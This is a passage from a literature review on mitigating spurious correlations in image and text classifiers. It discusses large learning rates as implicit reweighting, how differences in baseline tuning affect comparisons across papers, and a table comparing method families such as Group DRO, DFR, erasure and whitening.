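Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large learning rates act as a hidden form of reweighting. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature, and large updates make its scores grow quickly. Suppose the animal classifier uses only the background, with a score of 2.2 in favour of the species usually found against it. The 10 exceptions then account for 71% of the total loss. If the score grows to 5, their share rises to 99%, because the loss on each ordinary image falls almost to zero while the loss on each exception grows. The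 next updates therefore mainly correct the exceptions. In the experiments, accuracy on unbiased data correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training.

This explanation requires exceptions in the training data and a core feature that predicts the label almost perfectly, which all their spurious-correlation datasets were chosen to have. It may not apply to the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, where colour is the better predictor.

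The representation also changed with the learning rate. On the coloured digits, a measure of how selectively ResNet-18's units respond to the true class ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. Barsbey and colleagues didn't refit the last layer on balanced data, so this result isn't directly comparable with the finding that Group DRO improves mainly the last layer, although the two seem to conflict.

Large learning rates also made activations rarer. But accuracy and prunability started to improve at rates too low to have this effect, so rarer activation appears to be a by-product of large rates rather than the reason they help.

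### Do poorly tuned baselines explain the gains?

Barsbey and colleagues recommend a large learning rate as a baseline for any new method, but other settings can matter nearly as much. In a separate comparison on the coloured digits, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, and tuning the batch size, momentum, weight penalties or loss function gave between 89.7% and 91.8%. The worst values of these settings gave between 68% and 73%. Ordinary tuning might therefore match a method that gains 20 points over a badly tuned network on such data.

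On CelebA, tuning probably explains much less of the improvement. Changing the learning rate shifted worst-group accuracy by about seven points, whereas DFR and Group DRO gained about 44 points over standard training in *SAGE*, though the two results come from different networks.

Variation between papers' experiments could easily account for the smaller differences between methods. On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in the original experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), 68.8% in the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, and 73.2% in *SAGE*. Since this baseline varies by 13 points, a lead of two or three points over another paper's result is weak evidence that a method is better.

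Papers also differ in how much tuning the competing methods get. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses published results except on two datasets where some were missing, and there it reruns competitors with an equal tuning budget. Izmailov and colleagues tuned Group DRO for worst-group accuracy but didn't do the same for standard training. This probably exaggerates Group DRO's advantage before the refit, but it strengthens their main finding, because standard training produced equally good representations without the extra tuning.

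Delzer and Bender's comparison has a similar imbalance. They chose the uncorrected networks by ordinary validation accuracy, which favors networks that rely on the spurious feature, and most of the corrected ones by average group accuracy. They also trained only one starting network per dataset. Nobody knows how much a large learning rate would have narrowed the gap, and with only eight exceptions per small group, it might not have helped much.

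### The families compared

No study has tested all the families on the same data, so the evidence in the last column comes from different datasets and baselines.

| Family | Information needed | Sense of sparsity assumed | Known failure | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting for independence | Exceptions in the data, but no labels for them | Works best with few core features; rare activation makes it harder | Strong correlations leave a small effective sample size | Xu and colleagues' theorem for unlimited data, and SVI's lower errors on small synthetic datasets |
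| Correlation penalties and whitening | Class labels only, for most versions | None, though rare activation weakens covariance penalties | Units that mix core and spurious features can avoid the penalty | Gain of nine points on HANS from linear whitening, which also dropped half the coordinates |
| Sparsity limits with IRM | Several environments with different spurious correlations | Few core features | A spurious feature can replace core features that the limit excludes | Sparse IRM nearly matched training without the spurious feature on Colored Object |
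| Erasure and projection | Labels for the spurious feature | Concentrated spurious signal; sparse autoencoders also assume rare activation | Erasing across all classes can reverse the dependence | P-ClArC improved average group accuracy in all nine of Delzer and Bender's tests |
| Penalty on sensitivity to a direction | Labels for the spurious feature, or a known direction | Concentrated spurious signal | Results can depend heavily on the settings | RR-ClArC had the second-highest average in the same tests |
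| Representation-distance filters | Often no labels for training, but labels or human inspection for tuning | None, but the signal must be strong | Weak signals go undetected, and pruning hard examples can delete the exceptions | Li and colleagues' gains on five datasets |
| Group DRO and DFR | Group labels and enough exceptions | None | Small gains with eight exceptions per group | Gains of about 44 points on CelebA in *SAGE* |
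| Counterfactual distillation | A generative model and a reliable teacher | None | Lower worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 | Highest average group accuracy in six of Delzer and Bender's nine tests |
| Gradient projection in fine-tuning (GRASP) | No labels for the spurious feature | Concentrated spurious signal and a task spread over many directions | Can block the core feature in a simple task | No misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code |
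| Large learning rate | Exceptions in the data, and unbiased data to choose the rate | None; rare activation is a by-product | Small gain on CelebA | Differences of up to 54 points in Barsbey and colleagues' main experiments with standard SGD |
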